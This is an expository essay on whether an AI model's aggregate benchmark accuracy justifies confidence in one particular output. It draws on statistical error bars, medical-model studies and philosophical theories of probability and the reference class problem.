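# When Aggregate Evaluation Scores Can Justify Trusting a Single AI Output

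## What an average score measures

Developers evaluate AI models mostly by giving them large sets of questions with known answers and calculating the share of outputs that are correct. This share is the model's *accuracy*, the number that developers publish and customers compare. Accuracy describes a whole collection of outputs, but a user normally has just one, such as a diagnosis, a reading of a contract, or a block of code. Philosophers of probability have long asked whether a figure about a collection justifies confidence in a single member. Insurers face the same question when they price a policy for one customer, as do doctors when they quote a cure rate to one patient.

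*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, a student who gets stuck on a problem while studying for an algebra exam. He asks a language model, which answers 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, which are fixed, shared test sets. Should he believe that the answer to *his* problem is 42? Sometimes he can be 90% confident that it is, but that depends on facts about him and his problem that aren't part of the benchmark score.

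### Accuracy as an average

Amit and colleagues define accuracy as a probability. Start with a distribution μ over inputs, meaning a specification of how often each possible question comes up, and a function F* that gives the correct answer to each one. Draw a question x from μ and let the model produce an output y. The model is α-correct if

Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ α.

The question is drawn at random, and the output is also random because a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. If p(x) is the chance that the model answers question x correctly, its accuracy is the average of p(x) over all questions, weighted by how often each comes up.

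A model's accuracy depends on the distribution of questions it is tested on. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen language models on four sets of medical questions. One of the strongest, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 94.7% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, 83.8% on questions from Indian entrance exams, and 81.6% on questions about research abstracts. The form of the question mattered even more than its origin. Doctors who type a question into a chat window usually don't supply answer options, and removing the options from three of the four sets lowered the mean accuracy of twelve of the models from 82.3% to 50.9%.

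An accuracy figure also doesn't determine p(x) for any particular x. A model that is 95% accurate can fail every time on a group of questions that makes up no more than 5% of the distribution. Amit and colleagues describe a second character, Alice, who has one output in a high-risk setting. She can estimate the model's average correctness from labelled test cases, but the estimate gives her no guarantee about that output.

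### The margin of error

Take an invented medical question-answering model that gets 1,900 of 2,000 test questions right, an accuracy of 95%. The developer has tried only 2,000 of the many questions that doctors might ask, so the 95% is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is then

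SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0049,

where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of questions. That is about half a percentage point. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is just under one point, so it runs from about 94% to 96%. (The two 95s are a coincidence. The interval's 95% means that if the developer kept drawing fresh sets of 2,000 questions and computing an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.)

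The invented model is close to real ones. The two best models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested each scored 94.66% on the 1,273 licensing-exam questions, with an interval from 93.3% to 95.8%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent of one another. Suppose the 2,000 questions were five questions about each of 400 patients, and the model always got a patient's five questions all right or all wrong. The test would contain only 400 independent observations, and the margin would be about two points instead of one. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, roughly tripled when he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

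Someone might also care only about the 2,000 questions, say to compare two models on the same exam. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because the choice of questions no longer adds uncertainty. A user with a new question needs generalized accuracy, which requires assuming that the wider universe resembles the test.

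### How the errors are spread

The margin concerns the average and nothing else. Suppose that 90% of the questions are about common conditions and 10% about rare ones, and that the medical model does much better on the common ones:

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,800 | 1,782 | 18 | 99% |
| Rare | 200 | 118 | 82 | 59% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |

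The average is still 95%, and the margin of error is still about one point. Testing on two million questions would shrink the margin to about 0.03 points but wouldn't change the gap between 99% and 59%.

The reason lies in the variance of the scores. Miller splits it into two parts, the variation in p(x) from question to question and the variation between tries at the same question. When each score is simply right or wrong and the average is 95%, the two parts always add up to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, however the errors fall:

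- If the model has a 95% chance on every question, the variation between questions is 0 and the variation between tries is 0.0475.
- If it has a 99% chance on common questions and a 59% chance on rare ones, the parts are 0.0144 and 0.0331.
- If it always gets 95% of the questions right and always gets the other 5% wrong, they are 0.0475 and 0.

All three models have the same standard error when they answer each question once. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs either labels for the kinds of question or several answers from each model to each question. NIST's statisticians describe two real tests that differ in this way. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another.

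The available evidence suggests that real medical models' errors are concentrated on certain questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal counted how many of twelve models answered each of 3,076 questions correctly. Every model was right on 47% of the questions, and every model was wrong on 107 of them, or 3.5%. If each model's errors were independent of the question, there would be almost no questions that all twelve missed. Bad answer keys explain some of this concentration. When the researchers had a newer model audit the 107 questions, it rated the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. On the licensing exam, there were only 12 questions that all twelve models missed, and these account for 12 of the 68 errors that each of the two best models made.

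Evidence also supports the specific worry about rare conditions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term *hidden stratification* for cases where a model has a high average score but consistently fails on a clinically important minority of cases, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of complex rare cases, both general-purpose and specialised medical models struggled.

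*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which small open models answered yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the models detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, although one of them detected 64% of the cases of another abnormality. Their overall scores were only 53% and 52%, so a careful buyer would have rejected them. But half of the X-rays in that test showed the condition in question, a far higher share than in a clinic. If one X-ray in twenty showed a collapsed lung, a model that always answered "no" would score 95% on that question and miss every patient who had one.

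Errors don't always clump this way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) grouped easy questions into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. If errors were independent, a model would get four answers in a row right about 85% of the time at 96% accuracy and 92% of the time at 98%, so the errors within a family look fairly scattered. They were concentrated by subject, however, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers.

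### From the average to one case

Alice was asking for a guarantee, which is a lot to ask. A high average might still be decent *evidence* about one output. Philosophers call the step from a frequency in a group to a probability for one member of it *direct inference*, and the group that supplies the frequency is the *reference class*. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, has a homely example: 5% of dogs have fleas, Flint is the neighbour's dog, so the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. For the medical model the argument goes:

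1. The model answers 95% of questions of this kind correctly.
2. This is a question of this kind.
3. So the probability that the model's answer to this question is correct is 95%.

Logicians call this form of argument a *statistical syllogism*. It needs two more premises, which people seldom state.

One assumption is that the case in hand comes from the same draw as the test cases. Imagine that the developer shuffles 2,001 questions, sets one aside unread and tests the model on the rest. The question set aside could equally have been any of the 2,001. Statisticians call such cases *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, so a question's place in the order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. If the model gets 1,900 of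 the 2,000 tested questions right, about 95% is a sensible probability that it will get the remaining one right. (Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, gives 1,901/2,002, or 94.96%.) But a user's question isn't part of the developer's shuffle. Bob asked the model because he couldn't solve the problem himself, so his problem may be harder than those in the benchmark.

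The other unstated premise is that the user knows nothing further that bears on the case. Thorn sets out a rule that he traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Someone who is justified in believing that a proportion u of a class R has some property, and that c belongs to R, has a reason to give c a probability u of having it. The reason is *defeasible*, meaning that more information can cancel it. It lapses if the person is also justified in believing that c belongs to a narrower class within R where the proportion differs. Once the neighbour learns that Flint is a dachshund and that dachshunds have fleas at some other rate, the 5% for dogs in general no longer applies. (Flint belongs to many other groups as well, and choosing among them is a difficult problem.)

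If the developer then reads the question and finds that it concerns a rare disease, 95% may no longer be the right estimate, even though the question was drawn at random. A developer who has the score breakdown for rare and common diseases should lower their confidence in the answer from 95% to 59%, and would have raised it to 99% if the disease had been common. A developer without the breakdown has no other figure to use, so Reichenbach's rule keeps the estimate at 95%, though it would be odd not to feel less sure of it.

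### Four claims

People who cite a benchmark score in support of an output tend to slide between four claims:

- The model's rate is 95%.
- The next randomly drawn output is 95% likely to be right.
- This output is 95% likely to be right.
- This output is right.

The claim that the model's rate is 95% is about a population of questions. The test of 2,000 questions supports this claim to within about one percentage point, given Miller's assumption about where the questions came from. Facts about any particular user are irrelevant to it.

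The claim "the next randomly drawn output is 95% likely to be right" is about a procedure, and it applies before anyone has looked at the question. Given exchangeability, it follows from the average success rate. It also holds for the model that gets 99% of common questions and 59% of rare ones right, even though neither kind has a success rate of 95%. The draw gives a common question nine times in ten and a rare one one time in ten, so the probability of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

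A user needs both of the unstated premises to say that *this* output is 95% likely to be right. A doctor who knows the breakdown and can tell a common condition from a rare one should never say so about this model, because the right figure is always 99% or 59%. For someone who can't tell them apart, 95% may be the best available figure. The number therefore seems to describe the user's information as much as the output, and philosophers disagree about whether a single output has a probability that doesn't depend on what someone knows.

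A single output is either right or wrong, and an accuracy rate below 100% does not guarantee that it is right. The model answered 18 of the 1,800 common questions incorrectly, and a user who received one of those 18 answers could have cited the same 99% accuracy as a user who received a correct one.

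## What a probability for a single case could mean

A user wants to say, "This output is 95% likely to be right." But the 95% comes from counting right answers to 2,000 other questions, and this output is either right or wrong. Philosophers and statisticians have argued since the nineteenth century about what fact could make a claim like this true, usually using coins, dice and life insurance as examples, and they still disagree.

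In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie explained in the *New York Times* why she chose a preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". The statistician Philip Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes (*On Individual Risk*, 2018). If so, the figure came from counting cancers in a group, and Jolie took it as a fact about herself.

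Dawid distinguishes "groupist" theories of probability, which assign a probability to a collection, from "individualist" theories, which assign one to a single event. Defenders of groupist theories have to explain how the collection's probability applies to a member, while defenders of individualist theories have to explain how a single event's probability relates to frequencies. An accuracy score is clearly groupist, because it is calculated over a collection of outputs.

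### Frequencies

For a frequentist, a probability is a relative frequency. In the simplest version, it is the share of actual cases that turn out a certain way. This definition works well for "the model's rate is 95%" but badly for a single output. Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however biased it is. Likewise, a single output has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%.

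The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability using endless sequences instead of actual cases. On his theory, the probability of an outcome is the limit that its frequency approaches as the sequence goes on, provided that selecting cases by a rule that doesn't use their results would never change the limit. A single event isn't a sequence, so von Mises accepted that it has no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's health in detail. He would have said the same about the probability that one answer is right.

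Hájek objects that von Mises's rule excludes far too much. A million people aren't an infinite sequence either, so the rule would make any statement about the probability of death in a real population meaningless. It would do the same to any statement about a model's accuracy, unless the developer imagines an endless supply of questions, as Miller does with his "super-population". The objection seems fair, but it doesn't help the user much, because a single output wouldn't qualify even if the rule required only a very long sequence.

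Hans Reichenbach was also a frequentist, but he wanted to make sense of statements that give a probability for a single case. He treated such a statement as a wager, or "posit". Someone who says that an answer is 95% likely to be right is proposing to act as if it were right, and is rating that bet by how often similar bets succeed. The 95% is literally true only of the series of similar bets, and the answer itself has no probability. But each bet belongs to many series. A bet on the invented medical model's answer about a rare disease belongs to the series of bets on all its answers, 95% of which are right, and also to the series of bets on its answers about rare diseases, 59% of which are right.

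Most philosophers have given up on frequentism as a complete account of probability. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, tries to defend it by defining probabilities as *typical* long-run frequencies, meaning those that almost all starting conditions of a physical system would produce. He grants that this definition leaves out some of the ways people ordinarily talk about probability, and he accepts a second theory to cover those.

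### Tendencies

Karl Popper wanted probabilities for single events because physicists seem to use them, as when they say that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. Popper proposed that a probability is a *propensity*, a physical tendency to produce some outcome. Dawid compares this with arsenic, which has a propensity to kill whether or not anyone swallows it.

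Two quite different theories treat probability as a propensity, or tendency. In Popper's early version, and in Donald Gillies's later one, the tendency belongs to a repeatable set-up and is a tendency to produce certain frequencies in a long series. A fair die has a very *strong* tendency to land on three about one-sixth of the time. Ronald Giere, David Miller, James Fetzer and Popper in his later work attach the tendency to the single event instead. On their view, a particular throw of the die has a *weak* tendency to land on three, and 1/6 measures its strength. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, argued that single-case tendencies should replace long-run frequencies in the analysis of statistical laws.

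Only the single-event theory gives the user exactly what they asked for. On this theory, "this output is 95% likely to be right" is true if this run of the model, on this question, had a tendency of strength 0.95 to produce a right answer. But it is hard to say what "strength 0.95" means. Popper's early theory explained the number by a frequency. Without the frequency, as Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it's unclear why set-ups with such tendencies should give right answers about 95% of the time, or even why the strengths should obey the rules of probability. Stipulating that they do doesn't show that such tendencies exist. Gillies adds that nobody can test a claim about a single-event tendency. The run happens once, and either result is compatible with every strength between 0 and 1.

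Determinism causes a further problem. The philosopher David Lewis held that if the state of the world and its laws already fix an outcome, the outcome's objective chance is 0 or 1. Whether this applies to coins depends on their physics, but it applies to many computer programs, because engineers often build them to be deterministic.

### Degrees of belief

The remaining option is to treat the probability as a person's *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. The traditional way to measure a credence is by betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the model's answer is right. Someone who would buy or sell it for 95p has a credence of 0.95 that the answer is right. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose prices break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 95p for that ticket and 10p for one that pays £1 if the answer is wrong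 spends £1.05 and collects exactly £1.

Credences attach to single cases without any strain. If anything, they do it too easily. De Finetti asked only that a person's credences fit together, so a user who has read the benchmark results could still be 20% confident in the answer, as long as they were 80% confident that it was wrong. To make the score count for something, there has to be a rule that connects credences with the world. The best-known one is Lewis's *Principal Principle*:

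C(A | ch(A) = x) = x.

Here C is a reasonable person's credence at the start of inquiry, A is some event and ch(A) is its objective chance. If the person learns that the chance of A is x, and learns nothing else that bears on the outcome, they should believe A to degree x. The rule has an exception for what Lewis called *inadmissible* evidence, which is evidence about the outcome that isn't just evidence about its chance. Someone who has seen the coin land heads shouldn't stay at 1/2, and someone who has looked up the answer in a textbook shouldn't stay at 95%.

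Replacing the chance in Lewis's rule with a relative frequency gives direct inference, written as a rule for credences. De Finetti proved that a person is committed to this rule if they regard an endless series of cases as exchangeable. They must then be certain that the frequency of successes will approach a limit, and if they learned that limit, they would have to adopt it as their credence for each case. Dawid stresses how little this requires. A frequentist can apply a long-run rate to a single trial only if all the trials are alike in every relevant way, whereas de Finetti's theorem applies even to exam candidates whose abilities differ widely, as long as the person betting on them can't tell the strong from the weak. The theorem stops applying to a candidate called Karl once that person learns that Karl is particularly bright.

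### An argument about patients

Two philosophers of medicine have recently argued about whether credences solve the problem. In their example, 3% of a population has a heart attack within ten years, and the question is what that figure means for an individual patient.

In *Epidemiological Evidence* (2020), Fuller says people usually take a patient's risk to be a propensity, meaning the patient's own tendency to have the outcome. He thinks this is a mistake because patients vary so much. The rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% in common subgroups, so the average may be a poor estimate of any one person's tendency. He proposes that doctors treat the number as a credence, or degree of confidence. A doctor who knows only that 3% of patients have a heart attack can reasonably be 3% confident that this patient will have one, whatever the patient's real tendency. The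 doctor can also use experience and judgement to adjust a credence.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, accepts much of this. He notes that if determinism is true, every patient's probability could be 0 or 1 while 3% of them still had heart attacks. He also agrees about the doctor who knows only the 3%. But a doctor usually knows more, such as whether the patient has diabetes, smokes or is an athlete, and the rate is different in each of those groups. Calling the number a credence doesn't settle which rates the doctor should use or how to combine them. Hájek had argued that this problem afflicts every theory of probability. Devanesan's hardest case is a patient on two drugs. The doctor knows what each does alone, but together they might reinforce each other, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan thinks there is no rational credence to adopt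 without evidence about the combination. He also worries that relying on "clinical judgement" could allow credences that no evidence constrains. He thinks credences are supposed to track propensities, so the hard part is building a good causal model of the patient.

Devanesan is right that calling a probability a "credence" doesn't determine its value, but his own view seems weaker under determinism. If a patient's propensity is 1 and the doctor has no way to find that out, a credence of 3% doesn't track the propensity in any obvious sense. It reflects what the doctor knows, which is roughly Fuller's point.

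### Predictions instead of properties

Dawid also works in the other direction, from frequencies to probabilities for individual cases. He imagines a forecaster who uses an agreed body of information to give a probability for every case in a long series. He requires the forecasts to match the frequencies in every subset that someone could pick out with that same information, such as all the Tuesdays that followed two days of rain. This test is so strict that if two forecasters both pass it, their forecasts must get closer together as the series goes on. Frequencies therefore seem to determine the probabilities of individual cases after all.

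They do so only in the limit. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of cases and still pass, so the test never determines the number for any one case. No method is guaranteed to pass, either. The numbers also depend on the agreed information. A forecaster who knows more will give different probabilities from one who knows less, but across all the cases to which the less informed forecaster gives 40%, the better informed one's numbers will vary but average 40%. The medical model's 99% and 59% average to its overall 95% in the same way.

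Dawid concludes that every account of individual risk is wanting in some way, and he says in a footnote that there are no objective individual risks. He still accepts the term if people explain what they mean by it. When he gives a probability himself, he means the odds at which he would bet after considering everything he knows, and he invites others to judge him by comparing his past forecasts with what happened. He calls Jolie's 87% an "individualized risk", meaning the frequency among people who resemble her in a few chosen respects. He thinks such figures are extremely useful, though they don't measure something inside the person.

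Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that all probabilities are like this. He says each one is the output of a two-step prediction method. Someone first reduces the situation to a simple description, and then a predictor (a formula, a table, a computer model or a human expert) turns the description into a number. Jolie's doctors described her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Another doctor might have described her differently or used another table. Höltgen says Jolie was right to call the 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that the number depended on the method.

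Höltgen argues that everyone agrees on the odds of a roulette wheel because they all use the same description, a fair wheel, and gamblers can hardly ever predict better than that. Casino games would then be only an apparent counterexample. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted results more accurately on the same wheels, and used it in casinos.

Höltgen's view is close to Dawid's but doesn't require beliefs. A simple machine could take measurements, compute probabilities and act on them without believing anything. On this view, the claim "this output is 95% likely to be right" is incomplete because it doesn't name a method. Classifying the question as medical and looking up the model's score on medical questions gives 95%, while classifying it as a question about a rare disease and looking up the score for those gives 59%. Höltgen doesn't think one of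 these must be the true probability. He prefers whichever method's predictions add up to the right number of successes over the cases someone cares about, and he shows how that helps with decisions. It's less clear how his view helps someone who cares about only one case. He says that a good record gives some reason to trust the next prediction, but admits that the reason may be weak.

### A model that always gives the same answer

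Language models write by computing a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and then choosing one. With sampling switched off, the model always chooses the most probable token. If its weights (the numbers it learned in training) also stay fixed, the same question should get the same output every time. In practice, the output sometimes varies because the way servers group requests can affect rounding.

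Such a model gets a given question right on every run or wrong on every run, so its success rate on that question is 100% or 0%. Propensity theorists of both kinds have to agree, since neither the set-up nor the single run has a 95% tendency to produce a right answer. "This output is 95% likely to be right" could then express only the frequency of right answers across other questions, or the credence of someone who doesn't know whether the model gets this question right.

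Bob's algebra problem is an especially clear case, since 42 either solves it or doesn't. Someone who hasn't checked whether 7,919 is prime may be unsure, but the number has no tendency to be prime. The rules of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so anyone who is 90% sure of a piece of algebra is breaking them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Dawid's approach allows numbers between 0 and 1 here. A forecaster can use them for a system they believe is deterministic, as long as they lack the information that would settle the outcome.

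### A model that samples its answers

With sampling on, the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The success rate p(x) on a question x, whose average over all questions is the model's accuracy, can then be anything from 0 to 1. If q(y | x) is the probability that the model produces output y when it receives question x, then

p(x) = Σ q(y | x), summed over all the correct outputs y.

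When the output is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, an engineer with access to the model can read p(x) from the probability it computes for the correct letter. Longer answers have far too many correct versions for the engineer to add up their probabilities, so the engineer has to run the model repeatedly and count how often it is correct. If the success rate is near 95%, a hundred runs would estimate it with a standard error of about two percentage points.

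This makes p(x) a much clearer case of a propensity than most. It belongs to a repeatable set-up, as Gillies wanted, and the number has an explanation, because the program computes the probabilities and then samples from them. A strict determinist could still object that computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that begins from a starting value, the *seed*. Someone who knew the seed could work out the answer in advance, like Thorp and Shannon at the roulette table. On Lewis's view, the chance would then be either 0 or 1. Gillies's view still applies, because an engineer can repeat the procedure "run this model on this question with a new seed", and it has a stable success rate.

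But p(x) isn't the only frequency that could apply to a particular output. Dawid asks for the risk that Karl will fail his statistics exam. It could be how often Karl fails exams in general, how often other students fail statistics, or how often Karl would fail statistics if he took it again and again. All three are sensible, and they will usually differ. AI models raise the same problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal's study included licensing-exam questions that all twelve models missed. The success rate across models on any of those questions was zero, while the best models' rate across the whole exam was 94.7%. A model's own p(x) for such a question would be a third number.

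Repeated attempts seem to give the most specific of the three, but Dawid warns about them as well. Suppose that failing an exam shakes Karl's confidence and makes him likelier to fail again. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one green one. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The long-run share of red draws settles at a value that could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the early draws. The sensible probability of red on the first draw is 1/2, whatever that share turns out to be. A language model with fixed weights avoids this difficulty if every run starts afresh, but a chatbot that still has its earlier answers in the conversation may not.

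A user normally reads an output after the run is over, when the answer is already right or wrong, just as a coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails. The rate p(x) was the chance that the run would go well. The Principal Principle still has some force here. A doctor who knew that p(x) was 0.95, and who has since learned nothing that bears on the answer, should remain 95% confident. If the answer recommends ten times the usual dose, the doctor has learned something that does bear on it, and the principle no longer supports staying at 95%.

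Patterns of p(x) that all average 95% come apart once the model makes a mistake. Suppose a user asks a randomly drawn question, finds out that the answer was wrong, and asks the same question again in a fresh session:

| Pattern of p(x) | First answer right | Second answer right, if the first was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every question | 95% | 95% |
| 0.99 on common questions, 0.59 on rare ones | 95% | 66% |
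| 1 on 95% of questions, 0 on the rest | 95% | 0% |

The 66% comes from the mix of questions the model gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would on average get 9 of the 900 common ones and 41 of the 100 rare ones wrong. A wrong answer therefore has an 82% chance of being about a rare condition, and the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.18 × 0.99 + 0.82 × 0.59, or about 0.66.

Before the first answer, someone who knows only the average should be 95% confident in all three cases, because the sensible credence is the average of the possible values of p(x). The statement "this output is 95% likely to be right" is therefore equally acceptable for all three models as a claim about credence. As a claim about propensity, it is true of every run of the first model and of no run of the other two. The all-or-nothing model's chance of answering a given question correctly is always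 either 0 or 1, so a user who catches it in a mistake gains nothing by asking the same question again.

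## Choosing the group of past cases to judge an output by

A user who wants a figure for one output has to take it from some group of past cases, and every output belongs to many groups. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. His example is John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is thinking of living in Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics can be true, because few English people have consumption. Smith belongs to both groups, so moving looks like a bad idea based on the first statistic and a good idea based on the second. Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class.

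Now suppose that a doctor in Lisbon asks the invented medical model, in Portuguese, whether two drugs are safe together. The developer's 2,000 test questions included 400 about drug interactions and 50 in Portuguese, but only 3 that were both:

| Class of questions | Tested | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medical questions | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 94% to 96% |
| Drug interactions | 400 | 392 | 98% | 96% to 99% |
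| In Portuguese | 50 | 40 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| Drug interactions in Portuguese | 3 | 2 | 67% | 9% to 99% |

(These intervals come directly from the binomial distribution, because the standard-error formula is unreliable for very small samples.)

The doctor's question belongs to all four classes, but she wants one number. The scores for the larger classes hardly depend on how the model does in the smallest. Getting all three Portuguese drug-interaction questions right instead of wrong would raise the model's score from 97.5% to 98.25% on drug interactions and from 76% to 82% in Portuguese. The doctor treating Devanesan's patient on two drugs faces the same problem.

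### A problem for every theory of probability

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every theory of probability that gives people any guidance, not just frequentism, the theory Venn held. A propensity theorist has to say whether the tendency belongs to this model answering drug-interaction questions or to this model answering questions in Portuguese. Someone who defines probability by counting equally possible cases has to choose how to divide up the cases. De Finetti's theory escapes the problem because it allows any credences that are consistent with one another, but it doesn't help the doctor choose a credence. A follower of de Finetti who adds a rule that credences should follow frequencies has to choose which frequencies to use.

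Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what *the* probability of a right answer could be, if it differs from class to class. He thinks this has a solution. Textbooks usually define conditional probability in terms of unconditional probabilities,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which suggests that A has a probability of its own before anyone mentions B. Hájek would make conditional probability basic instead. The probability that the answer is right *given that the question is about drug interactions* is then 98%, and the probability that it is right *given that the question is in Portuguese* is 80%. These statements don't conflict, just as a passenger can be moving relative to the track and at rest relative to the train.

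The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities someone should use, and making conditional probability basic doesn't solve it. The doctor can accept all four figures and still not know how confident to be in the answer. She can't settle this by conditioning on everything she knows, because nobody has tested the model on enough questions that are in Portuguese, concern these two drugs and this patient, and were asked on a Tuesday.

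### Narrow classes and small samples

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. According to *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023), the philosophers Thorn and Wallmann have both shown formally that choosing the narrowest class makes predictions as accurate as possible. But the doctor doesn't know the model's true success rate in her narrowest class, only how it did on three questions.

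Let p be the true success rate on Portuguese drug-interaction questions. An estimate from three questions has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/3, while the 98% from the broader drug-interaction class has a squared error of about (0.98 − p)². If p is 0.85, these errors are 0.043 and 0.017, so the broader class gives the better estimate even though its figure is 13 points too high. The three questions give a better estimate only if p is below about 0.72 or almost exactly 1. However, the doctor would have to know p to use this calculation.

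More testing would help, but the number of questions needed grows quickly as the class gets narrower. If the true rate is near 90%, the developer would need about 140 Portuguese drug-interaction questions to estimate it to within five percentage points. But the doctor's patient may also be elderly, pregnant, or have kidney disease. If each additional feature halved the class, ten features would reduce 2,000 test questions to about two.

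The narrowest possible class contains only the case being judged. An American court came close to using such a class when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, whom officers at New York's JFK airport had caught in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, and he had made at least seven earlier trips. The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, but that judgment was overturned because the estimate lacked "specific evidence". A new estimate then came from an analysis of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK. As Buchholz notes, commentators have asked why this was the right class, when Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers at JFK and the class of Nigerian smugglers at any airport. His job also put him in the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge.

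Reichenbach's advice also doesn't always lead to one class. If the doctor sets aside the class of three, she is left with the drug interactions class and the Portuguese class. Neither contains the other, so she still has to choose between 98% and 80%. Buchholz gives the example of men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair. Both classes are narrower than the class of all men, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two is narrower.

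### Relevant features and competing intervals

Wesley Salmon tried in 1971 to stop people from narrowing a class for no reason. He called a feature C *statistically relevant* to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Under his rule, the user divides a class by every feature known to be relevant and no others. A class is *homogeneous* if no relevant feature divides it further, and the user chooses the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. The doctor can then ignore the day of the week, unless it affects how well the model performs.

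The rule is hard to apply to her question because, with so few data, the answer depends on where she starts. Suppose she starts with the drug-interaction questions and asks whether language is relevant. The model got 390 of the 397 in other languages right and 2 of the 3 in Portuguese. If language made no difference, at least one of the eight errors would fall among the three Portuguese questions about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that language matters, and it just misses the usual 5% cut-off. If she accepts it, she judges the output by those three questions alone, and if she doesn't, she uses all 400, with a score of 98%. Now suppose she starts with the Portuguese questions and asks whether topic is relevant. The model got 38 of the 47 on other topics right, or 81%, and 2 of the 3 on drug interactions. She has no real evidence of a difference, so she uses all 50, with a score of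 80%.

Henry Kyburg's rules for competing classes use intervals instead of single figures. Two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. When a class conflicts with one of its own subclasses, the user drops the broader class. The user then looks for the most precise interval that conflicts with no other. If two intervals conflict and neither class contains the other, the user has to take a range that covers both. (This is the version that Kyburg published with Choh Man Teng in 2001.)

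The intervals for drug interactions and for Portuguese both conflict with the interval for all questions, so the doctor drops the overall score. These two intervals also conflict with each other, and neither class contains the other. The interval for the three questions is so wide that it conflicts with none of the others. She therefore gets a range of 66% to 99%.

That seems an honest description of her position, but it is fragile. With the exact intervals used here, the drug-interaction interval fits inside the interval for the three questions by only 0.03 of a percentage point. If the model had got one more of the other drug-interaction questions right, the two intervals would conflict. The doctor would then have to drop the class of 400 because of the class of 3, and her range would become 66% to 90%, so a better test result would have made her less confident in the model.

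### The generality problem

Epistemologists have a similar problem. *Reliabilists* hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But each episode of forming a belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a *type* of process can be right 95% of the time, and each episode belongs to many types. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) gives the example of Jones, who comes to believe that he has won the lottery. He formed the belief by reading the local newspaper, which is probably a reliable process, but also by reading, which probably isn't. Choosing the right type is the *generality problem*. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to do it, and they called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". The Lisbon doctor's belief in the model's answer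 also belongs to several types, because she is trusting a medical model, trusting it about drugs and trusting it in Portuguese.

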